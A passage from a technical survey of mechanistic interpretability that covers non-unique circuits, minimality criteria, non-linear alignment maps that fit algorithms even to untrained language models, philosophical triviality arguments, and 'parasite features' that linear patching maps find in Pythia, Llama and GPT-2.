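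The guarantee fails when the right explanation is missing from the list. In ten of the networks, the pointer's bit correctly encodes its size, but the output depends on the pointer's colour through a second route instead of on the bit. The bit and the second route agree on every observed image, much like `x2` and `x1` in the puzzle. With image edits alone, the certificates were correct about behaviour. When Khanzadeh and colleagues also allowed patches to the bits, every certificate for changes to at most two variables was wrong. All 64 candidates imply that the pointer's bit affects the output, so a procedure that tests only where the candidates disagree never tests that assumption. Twenty more random interventions exposed 93% of these false certificates.

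This method suits networks built with one unit per digit. In an ordinary network, the auditor would first have to find the variables, and Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings at that step.

### Whether the explanations have to compete

Some philosophers and researchers would not expect a unique explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition regardless of what we want to explain, and argues that no single level of description is the mechanistic one. In the formal account in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), an interpretation changes with the chosen level of abstraction, and every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

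This is right about the layered XOR network, where the two programs describe different stages of one computation, but it doesn't account for most of the explanations Méloux and colleagues counted. Their 85 circuits are all parts of one network at the same level of detail, and the gate readings are different labelings of the same neurons. Some of the circuits may be smaller ones with extra neurons added, as in the four-unit example, but those neurons are redundant and don't change the level of detail.

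Méloux and colleagues suggest, more pragmatically, that an explanation may be good enough if it supports prediction and control, even if others exist. All 85 circuits are good enough for prediction on the four XOR inputs, since they give the same outputs. Control is more demanding. In the four-unit network, someone who trusted the circuit of $c$ and $d$ might disable $c$ to change the answer on (1,0), but the answer would stay the same. Having many explanations is harmless only if they agree, and are right, about the effects of the interventions one intends to make. The digit audit can certify this only if the list of candidates includes the correct explanation.

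### The same test in GPT-2

GPT-2 also has more than one circuit for the same task, although the XOR counts themselves might not generalise to language models, because XOR has only four inputs and a tiny network may have unusual freedom. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) looked for alternative circuits for name completion in GPT-2 by penalising the search for reusing connections. It found two circuits that always preferred the right name with every other connection set to zero. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they share only 96, or 4.1% of the combined set. That is about twice the 46 or so expected by chance, but still very small. The circuits from 20 such searches had just 11 connections in common.

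Non-uniqueness therefore extends beyond toy networks. It is less clear whether GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits, as Chen and colleagues believe it does. They also found that a route of only three connections, from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, chose the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it works against the right answer. In the isolated route, its queries and keys receive no input, so it cannot single out a name. It probably lowers each name's score once per occurrence, which would solve the task by penalising the repeated name twice. What a route does in isolation may therefore differ from what it does in the intact model.

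### How far stricter criteria help

Stricter tests removed much of the variation among the circuits but did not leave a single circuit. When Chen and colleagues used a search method called edge pruning and required only the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. When they required the circuits to match GPT-2's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. With another method, ACDC, replacing unused activations with values from other prompts instead of zeros raised the share of connections common to all the circuits from 4% to 29%.

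Another option is to demand the smallest explanation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a circuit that combines six parts by XOR:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 16 give this output on every input. Checking those 16 against each grade gives:

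| Grade | Requirement | Sets that pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | 16 | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 8 | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 5 | $v_2,v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | 1 | $v_1$ |

The weakest grade of minimality excludes none of the circuits here, and only the strictest leaves just one. Common search methods remove one part at a time. Hadad and colleagues show that such a search can guarantee at most local minimality unless the faithfulness test has further properties.

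The 159 mappings in the XOR network were already minimal in their own sense, so minimality alone was not enough to choose among them. Restricting the allowed mappings, as DAS does, can also reduce their number. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that without any restriction, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network under mild assumptions. But a preference for small circuits can also favour an incomplete account. In the four-unit XOR network, the strictest grade leaves a tie between $a,b$ and $c,d$, and choosing either pair would leave out half of the units that produce the answer.

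## Untrained language models that pass the test

DAS looks for variables by rotating a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function in place of the rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel (2025) call such a function an *alignment map*. They prove that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. They also found near-perfect matches in randomly initialized language models.

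### The theorem

The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Text meets this condition, and so do digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that produces it, with a strictly higher score than any other answer.
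4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, even though ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier work suggests that nearly every token remains reachable in practice.

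A small example shows how the construction works. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the task is to say whether the number is above 2.5. The network stores the input $x$ as the state $(x,0)$ and answers "yes" if the first entry is above 2.5. Here is a roundabout algorithm for the same task:

```
odd    = 1 if x is odd, otherwise 0
answer = yes if x + odd > 3, otherwise no
```

Nothing in the network computes whether $x$ is odd, but an unrestricted map can make the two agree on every patch:

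1. Send each state $(x,0)$ to the new coordinates $(x,x)$. Assign the first coordinate to `odd` and leave the second spare. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
2. Patch the first coordinate from source $s$ into base $b$, which gives $(s,b)$. If $s$ and $b$ differ, no input produces this pair, so we can still choose which state it corresponds to.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer for $b$ with `odd` taken from $s$. If it is "yes", send $(s,b)$ back to the state $(5,\,10s+b)$. If it is "no", send it to $(0,\,10s+b)$. The second entry keeps these states distinct, so the map stays invertible.

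With 3 as the base and 2 as the source, the algorithm computes 3 + 0 and outputs "no". The patched coordinates are (2,3), which the map sends back to (0,23), and the network also outputs "no". The two outputs match for all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 100%. The parity calculation takes place in step 3, when we construct the map.

A rotation could not do this. When the base is 3 and the source is 4, the algorithm answers "no", but after any rotation the first entry of the patched state is between 3 and 4, so the network answers "yes".

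The general proof repeats the construction layer by layer. Because the inputs form a list, they occupy only a tiny part of the space of states, and a whole region of states produces each answer, so there is always room for another patched state. Zaghw and colleagues point out that a match under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction is supposed to show this by giving each variable its own coordinates, but here every coordinate holds the entire input, so the assignment does not help locate the variables.

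The example also shows that a network can score well without being able to do the task. Suppose the network answers "yes" only when the first entry is above 4.5. It then answers "no" to all four inputs and is right half the time. The same map still gives the correct answer for the 12 pairs in which base and source differ, and for two of the other four, so the IIA is 87.5%. The algorithm does not strictly abstract this network, because the two disagree when nobody intervenes. That disagreement has little effect on IIA, which is an average over patched runs.

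### Experiments on small networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not whether anyone could find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, whose input can always be recovered from its output. They could make this map more complex by adding layers or widening them.

They first returned to the same–different task, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the IIA for the two relations showed the familiar drop in the later layers. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. The later layers may therefore still encode the two relations despite the low linear scores. However, the high non-linear scores don't prove that those layers use the relations, because the most complex map also reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

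The exception was an algorithm that stores only the first object and computes everything else in the last step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists for it too. To find out why, the researchers checked 1.28 million inputs. No two had the same hidden state, so the network had not discarded the first object completely, but many of the states were very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between any two sampled states was about 0.0003, while states that led to different answers were at least 0.09 apart on average across repeated samples.

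A map would have to separate these crowded states to use the first object. When the researchers trained one on 1.28 million interventions, its IIA did not exceed 55% even on the training data. With only 1,000 interventions, its training IIA exceeded 99%. They concluded that the reversible network was probably too small to learn the complicated function in the proof.

A further experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms for it are:

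```
left   = pair 1 matches and pair 2 matches
right  = pair 2 matches and pair 3 matches
answer = left or right
```

```
middle = pair 2 matches
outer  = pair 1 matches or pair 3 matches
answer = middle and outer
```

The researchers trained one network to hold `left` and `right` in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to hold `middle` and `outer`. With linear maps on that layer, the correct algorithm scored perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first and about 0.65 in the second. The more flexible non-linear maps almost removed this correct distinction in the first network and removed it completely in the second, where both algorithms scored perfectly.

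### Name completion with random weights

Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied name completion in four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named in the prompt, then outputs the other name.

Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps at the middle layer, the algorithm aligned with all four models, and the alignment was perfect when their weights were random. The trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their untrained versions. This may be because small models' states come to point in similar directions late in training, which would make the information in them harder to separate.

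The researchers also followed the 410M model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | Mostly similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy and is near-perfect only at the end |

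The complexity needed for a perfect match therefore fell as the model learned the task. This suggests that measuring how simple a map can be and still succeed is more useful than measuring the best score any map can reach. A linear map is an imperfect gauge, though, because its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

The results mostly held across five other training runs of the 410M model. One of these models never learned the task, and the researchers could not find an alignment in another, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

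These findings lead to what the paper calls the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. For researchers who allow every map, every algorithm fits the network, and they have no principled rule for balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers of computation face a similar problem when they ask what makes a physical system run a program. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes the *simple mapping account*, which says that a system implements a computational model if some function pairs the system's states with the model's states so that their transitions correspond. The account is attractive because it fits many kinds of computational model and relies only on the well-understood idea of a structure-preserving map.

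In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that on such an account every ordinary physical system would implement every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a fixed set of states. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$, and the automaton alternates between A and B. If we define A as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition* describes John Searle's similar claim from 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar.

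Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. A natural requirement is that the correspondence also hold in situations that never arose. The definitions of A and B above label only four moments in the rock's history, so they don't specify what would have followed if the rock had started differently. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those among the model's components.

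These conditions seem to exclude the rock, but they may not be enough. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a rejoinder that one can match even the full set of hypothetical transitions if one may define the system's states freely. The theorem about alignment maps is a result of this kind. Putnam's result, as *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes it, covers only automata without input or output. The newer theorem covers automata with both, and the match holds for every intervention that real inputs can supply. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore consider it a stronger triviality argument, which probably also applies to the earlier causal accounts of implementation.

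According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defenders of computational theories of mind have generally accepted that an unrestricted mapping is fatal to their theories and have added constraints. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation, limiting the allowed translations can serve as such a constraint.

### A defence based on explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider narrowing the class by admitting only states that are natural in some metaphysical sense, or by requiring an independent theory of what the states represent. Either restriction would need support from outside the interventionist view of causation, which holds that an explanation's main purpose is to show what would happen under different conditions. They argue that even a strange translation fully meets that standard, because it lets us set any variable in the algorithm without disturbing the others,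 and the output always matches the algorithm's.

They therefore accept a minimal notion of implementation that includes the strange cases, but hold that some true claims of implementation don't explain much. They even suggest reading the theorem as a method for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm.

By the third assumption, for each answer, every layer has some state that produces it. Someone who can write any state into a layer can therefore get any answer from the network without the algorithm. In the parity example, we had to compute the algorithm's prediction first and then choose a state that produced it. The recipe lets us control the network, but it gives no reason to think that the network has anything to do with parity.

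Their case for looking beyond implementation is much stronger. They argue that it would be hard to ask for more than a causal match if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. In practice, we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. Most tasks are also open-ended, so no finite test covers them. A good explanation should therefore help us predict behaviour in new cases, which requires the system to encode an algorithm in a way that it can apply to new inputs.

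As evidence, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear translations and found that locating a model's variables helped to predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that compares prices might be given the same question in Turkish lira. The model tended to answer correctly when it had matched the new input to the existing algorithm.

On this view, whether to admit non-linear maps is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between brains and artificial networks or between tasks. The view also explains what is wrong with the parity map. We built the map from a table of the 12 mixed pairs, which doesn't cover an input of 5.

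### What generalisation can rule out

Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that their theorem proves a perfect map exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

In the main name-completion experiment, the training and test data used the same names but different sentences. The researchers then trained a map for the 410M model on one set of names and tested it on another. With random weights, they could no longer find an alignment, even with complex maps. With trained weights, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. This test distinguished the trained model from the untrained one without excluding non-linear maps, as a generalisation criterion should. Similarly, in the earlier control, an alignment for a randomly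 initialised LLaMA failed when the prompts varied.

Generalisation is harder to use as a criterion when the test inputs resemble the training inputs. In the same–different experiments, each object is a random vector, so the test objects were almost certainly new, but the map still reached over 80% on an untrained network. The map may have learned to compare objects itself, and testing it on new objects of the same kind would not reveal this. Similarly, the two algorithms for three pairs both scored almost perfectly on held-out data in networks trained to use only one of them. Distinguishing a calculation by the network from a calculation by the map requires changing the inputs so that the two would give different results.

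Geiger, Harding and Icard are somewhat reassured that the maps were hard to learn, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks failed. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but similar maps succeeded for the other two same–different algorithms and for name completion. The difficulty of learning the maps therefore only partly prevents untrained models from passing the test.

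Measuring accuracy without patches is a simpler safeguard. It would have excluded the untrained language models and the 31M and 70M models, since none of them can do the task. It can't help when the network does the task well and several algorithms would all give the right answers, which is the usual situation in interpretability.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 presentation, proposes taking hypotheses from established theories of language, such as rules of vowel harmony, which would discourage researchers from testing arbitrary algorithms. But the name-completion algorithm was already sensible and still fitted untrained models, so researchers who constrain their hypotheses still need to constrain the maps.

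### Whether linearity is a principled limit

The best argument for linear maps is that a network's next matrix can read a linear feature directly. The experiments also give some support, because linear scores rose with the language model's competence and identified the right algorithm in the networks trained on three pairs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say the language model results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't formalise this intuition. They also note that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no prior reason to expect all their information to be linear.

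The evidence for non-linear encodings is mixed, partly because "linear" has more than one meaning. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged along a helix. Neither feature is a single direction, but each can lie in a subspace with a few dimensions. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle, so DAS can in principle patch the day of the week. Olah and Jermyn define linearity by whether features add and scale, and allow a linear feature to have several dimensions.

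The "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks are a clearer counterexample, because a vector's length indicates a symbol's position. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) groups circles and onions as schemes in which a feature is an angle or a magnitude instead of a direction. The difference between them matters for patching because no flat subspace separates the layers of an onion.

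An encoding can also look non-linear because researchers have chosen the wrong variable. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on the board game Othello had a non-linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear one by labelling each piece "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When a search for a linear encoding fails, researchers may therefore have reason to try an algorithm with different variables before they try a non-linear map.

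Neuroscientists disagree about linear mappings too. Some consider them unnecessarily restrictive, while others think that arbitrary linear mappings already allow too much.

Researchers who use probes to read variables from activations had much the same dispute before causal abstraction became popular. If a layer retains everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can recover any variable computable from the input, whether or not the network uses it. A simple probe might miss information that is present, and a complex one might learn the task itself.

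Researchers proposed several remedies in response to that dispute. Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels. Pimentel and colleagues reported accuracy at each level of probe complexity, and Voita and Titov measured how much information it takes to describe the labels using the probe. Researchers still did not agree on how complex a probe should be. The same problem returns when interventions use a flexible alignment map, although interventions had seemed to avoid it by testing whether a network uses the information a probe detects.

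For now, linearity is a convenient limit with some evidence behind it. A linear feature would be easy for the next matrix to use, but a network could also decode a variable over several later layers. A more principled limit would depend on what those layers can compute, but researchers have not yet agreed on one. Reporting how the score changes with the map's complexity, on inputs chosen to differ from the training data, would at least make the assumption visible. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues similarly recommend more expressive maps when simple ones fail, together with strict checks for false pathways. They apply those checks to linear maps as well, because these can also find features that the network does not use for the task.

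## False features found by linear maps in agreement and addition

Limiting alignment maps to linear ones blocks the construction that fits any algorithm to any network that solves the task, but it does not block every false match. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, describes linear maps that combine two unrelated directions in a layer, one that encodes some information and another that changes the output. Patching then makes the information appear to control the output, although the network never connects the two. They call the result a *parasite feature*. One of their examples is the carried 1 in addition, a variable that other researchers had seriously proposed.

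### A gender neuron with no outgoing weights

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", but not in gender. Sutter and colleagues invented a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine singular subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are".

Suppose some direction in a layer of a competent model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A second model is identical except for one extra neuron in that layer, whose value is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The extra neuron has no outgoing weights, so both models behave the same on every input.

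Some made-up numbers show how patching can mislead here. Write the relevant part of the layer's state as (gender neuron, number direction), and suppose the model chooses a plural verb when the second entry is above zero:

| Subject | State | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| The man | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| The woman | (1, −0.5) | is |
| The men | (−1, 0.5) | are |
| The women | (1, 0.5) | are |

Let "The man" be the base and "The woman" the source. Copying the gender neuron gives (1, −0.5), and the verb is still "is". Patching along the number direction changes nothing, because both subjects are singular. But patching along the direction halfway between them, at 45° to each, gives

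$$(-1,-0.5)+\frac{2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,\,0.5),$$

and the verb becomes "are". The patch from "The man" into "The woman" gives (0, −1.5), and the verb is "is". Gender now seems to control the verb.

The arithmetic is the same as for the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. But a dormant direction hardly varies on ordinary inputs, whereas this model uses the number direction for every subject, so the patched state may look normal. A linear map that is not a rotation can read the gender neuron alone and write along (1, 0.5). Patching "The woman" into "The man" then gives (1, 0.5), the same state as "The women", so a check for divergent states would find nothing unusual. The reverse patch is easier to detect because it gives (−1, −1.5), which is further along the number direction than any subject in the table.

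### When a linear map can join two directions

A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by a feature. Every input with the feature lies above a threshold $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ along this direction, and every input without it lies below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$. A *steering direction* controls the output. Above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ along this direction, the network gives the output the algorithm would give if the feature were present, and below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$, the output it would give if the feature were absent. The definition does not constrain the output between those two thresholds.

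Sutter and colleagues prove that if a layer has both directions and its states are well enough separated, some invertible linear map makes the algorithm match the network. The network does not have to connect the two directions. The proof relies on a freedom that rotations lack. Patching one coordinate under an invertible linear map gives

$$h^*=h_b+\big[r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big]\,w,$$

where $r$ is the direction the patch reads and $w$ the direction it writes. These can differ, as long as $r\cdot w=1$. The map can therefore read the discriminative direction, write mostly along the steering direction, and amplify the difference on the way.

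Let $\kappa$ be the distance the state moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. It has to meet two requirements:

- If base and source differ in the feature, they are more than $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ apart, and the patch must carry the state past the correct steering threshold. This works for every state if $2\delta_{\text{disc}}\,\kappa>\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the furthest that any ordinary state lies from zero along the steering direction.
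- If base and source share the feature, the patch must not push the state across a threshold. This holds if $\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}<\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. Here $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between inputs that share the feature's value, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from any ordinary state to a steering threshold.

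Some value of $\kappa$ meets both requirements when

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}>\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}.$$

This is the theorem's separation condition, along with the requirement that the two directions are not parallel. The separation condition requires inputs with the same feature value to lie close together along the discriminative direction, relative to how far they are from the steering thresholds. Suppose $\delta_{\text{disc}}=1$, inputs of the same class differ by at most 0.2, ordinary states lie up to 0.5 from zero along the steering direction, and the steering thresholds are at ±2. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}=1.5$, and any $\kappa$ between 1.25 and 7.5 works.

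A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify. The proof for rotations therefore needs stricter conditions:

$$\delta_{\text{disc}}>\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}},\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{spread}}+\varepsilon^{\text{steer}}_{\text{spread}}<2\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}},$$

where $\varepsilon^{\text{steer}}_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a class along the steering direction. The example fails the first condition, because 1 is less than 2.5. The printed proof patches along the discriminative direction minus the steering direction, which pushes the output the wrong way. Patching along their sum fixes this under the same conditions.

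Both theorems also require the unpatched network to follow the algorithm, an assumption the paper does not list. Otherwise the network and the algorithm disagree when an input is patched with itself, because that patch changes nothing. The copied model does not meet this requirement. It continues "The woman" with "is" where the invented rule requires "are", so the rule fails when both base and source are feminine.

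This assumption narrows the cases in which a parasite can occur. If a network follows the algorithm and all its ordinary states lie beyond the steering thresholds, each state must be on the side that matches its feature. The steering direction then encodes the feature itself. A network that gives the right answers can therefore contain a parasite only if some of its ordinary states lie between the thresholds, where small movements don't change the answer.

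### The invented rule in Pythia-1B

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B, a language model that handles actual agreement in number and gender well. They patched the residual stream at the subject's last token, training on 400 pairs of prompts and testing on 50. In some pairs, both subjects had the same gender, and for these the training target was no change. The experiment therefore tests whether changing the gender can shift the verb, not whether the model obeys the rule.

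They scored each patch with a measure from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of grammatical tasks:

$$\text{odds score}=\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}\right).$$

Here $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the verbs that go with the base and the source, $p$ is the probability before the patch, and $p^*$ is the probability after it. A score of 0 means no effect. If "is" falls from 60% to 20% while "are" rises from 20% to 60%, the score is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The score is also 2.2 if "is" goes from 90 times as likely as "are" to 10 times, so a high score does not guarantee that the preferred verb changed.

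The researchers compared an ordinary rotation with a map they call *rotation+linear*, which rotates the whole state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The patch replaces one of those two coordinates. The linear map adds at most four adjustable numbers, but it lets the patch read one direction and write along another. In Pythia-1B, rotation+linear produced strong effects in many layers, while rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

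The difference between the maps was less clear in two other models. The table gives the odds score in the best layer for each map:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation+linear |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |

A score of 2.53 means the patch multiplied the relative odds of the two verbs by more than 12, so ordinary DAS can find a parasite too. Rotation+linear includes every rotation as a special case, so its lower scores in GPT-2 Medium must come from training rather than from limits on what the map can express.

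Arora and colleagues had already warned that DAS can make a model produce arbitrary mappings from inputs to outputs. In Pythia-1B, DAS had an average odds score of 10.74 across their grammatical tasks, compared with 3.66 for directions from linear probes. After they adjusted for how well each method could produce an arbitrary mapping, DAS scored 3.34 and probes 4.24.

A second invented task suggests that testing on new words is not enough to expose a parasite. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and then had to name the sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the noun's topic control the answer, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, patches between topics multiplied the odds of the target answer over the other by about 37. This makes sense if the model represents the topic,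 because the discriminative direction will then work for new nouns too. However, the patches were not clean, since they shifted the odds score by an average size of 1.5 even when base and source had the same topic.

The gender rule would not mislead a careful researcher because Pythia-1B does not follow it when nobody intervenes. Sutter and colleagues call such an invented feature benign. The addition task is more worrying, since the model answers correctly and the proposed variable is plausible.

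### The carried one in Llama-3.1-8B

People add two-digit numbers by adding the ones, carrying 1 if the total exceeds 9, and then adding the tens. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that language models do the same. One can test this with 27 + 64, which has a carry, as the base and 18 + 11, which has none, as the source. If a patch transfers only the carry, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

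DAS with a rotation did poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, its IIA averaged 54% across layers and reached 65% in the best one. A patch that did nothing would score about 25%, because half the test pairs always require a change and about half of the rest require none. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the model might have no carry variable or might encode it non-linearly, and hoped that more complex feature spaces would work better. In the later competition that Arad and colleagues organised, a version of DAS with an added non-linear function also reached 65% in its best layer.

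With rotation+linear, Sutter and colleagues aligned the carry accurately in the same model. They then trained the map at layer 20 to make the presence of a carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, and reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition would add 7 to the total because the ones digits sum to more than 9. The high score for 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a carry, though a real carry variable could also have produced it. A researcher following the benchmark's advice might have taken that score as a discovery.

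### Moving prompts around the plane

The linear part of the map acts on two coordinates, so Sutter and colleagues could plot how the output changes across the plane they define. They moved randomly chosen test prompts to points in the plane and recorded the output, using layer 4 of Pythia-1B and layer 20 of Llama. They call these plots *intervention landscapes*.

In both tasks, the ordinary prompts formed two separate groups along one diagonal, inside a region where the output did not change. The output changed along the other diagonal. For addition, the answer rose by 10 towards one end and fell by 10 towards the other.

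Simplified coordinates show how this layout produces a successful patch. If sums without a carry are at (−1, 1) and sums with one are at (1, −1), copying the first coordinate from a sum with a carry into one without gives (1, 1), at the end where the answer rises by 10. The reverse patch gives (−1, −1), at the end where it falls by 10. But copying both coordinates moves the base to the source's position, inside the region of no change. If the plane held the carry, copying both coordinates should change the answer at least as reliably as copying one.

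For actual number agreement, by contrast, singular prompts lay in the region where the model chose singular verbs and plural prompts lay in the region where it chose plural verbs, so one direction could both separate the prompts and steer the verb. In the best layer, the odds score was 4.3, which corresponds to multiplying the relative odds by about 74.

The contrast with the gender task arises partly because every subject was singular, so the prompts could hardly have occupied both number regions. The design of the addition task allowed prompts with and without a carry to lie where they would change each other's answers, so the addition landscape is better evidence of a parasite.

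### Removing the plane

Sutter and colleagues also deleted the plane from Llama's residual stream at layer 20, by setting its two coordinates to zero on every prompt:

| Intervention at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| Remove a random plane (average of ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the model relied on the plane for the carry, removing it should make the tens digit wrong in a large share of sums. A fall of 0.3 percentage points is strong evidence that the model does not rely on it. The plane may still have some minor use, since removing it did slightly more damage than removing a typical random plane.

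The evidence is incomplete because later components may compensate for the ablation, as in self-repair, and other directions may hold a second copy of the carry. The ablation also tests only the point of the landscape where both coordinates are zero. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, neither check rules out a carry that the model represents non-linearly.

The ablation also makes the steering directions harder to distinguish from dormant ones. In the agreement example, the model uses the steering direction whenever it chooses a verb. But in the addition example, ordinary sums stay in the middle of the landscape and removing the whole plane has little effect, so the direction that adds or subtracts 10 may be nearly dormant.

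Other work on the same model makes a separate carry at layer 20 less likely, because the model would already have computed the sum by then and would have little use for a carry. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found that three-digit addition depends almost entirely on the last token from about layer 16. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the MLP in layer 18 then combines the two numbers into their sum. DAS could locate the two inputs separately just before this MLP and their total just after it. Copying the total from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. The paper traces the addition to 28 neurons in that MLP, which compute the sum in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10.

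Information about the carry can still be readable from a model's states. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when language models add several numbers, their states for a given output digit form separate groups according to the incoming carry. This separation would provide a direction that distinguishes the carries, whether or not later computation uses it. Transformers can also represent the carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication model that does so at space tokens placed before each output digit.

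### What makes two directions independent

Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a combination of two "causally independent" directions, but concede that independence is hard to define inside a network. They offer two conditions they believe are generally sufficient.

*Data-level independence* means that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. This is a judgement about language, and a model may have learned an association that it should not have. The criterion is also no use for addition, because a carry raises the tens digit. Researchers are most likely to mistake a parasite for a real feature when it fits a sensible algorithm, and such algorithms usually connect related features.

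*Subspace-level independence* means that moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output. Researchers can test this, and the landscape is one such test, within a single plane. The result depends on which interventions they allow, as with the two always-equal inputs in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*.

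The result also depends on how one describes the network. The copied model with the gender neuron fits this program:

```
a    = number + gender
b    = number - gender
verb = plural if a + b > 0, otherwise singular
```

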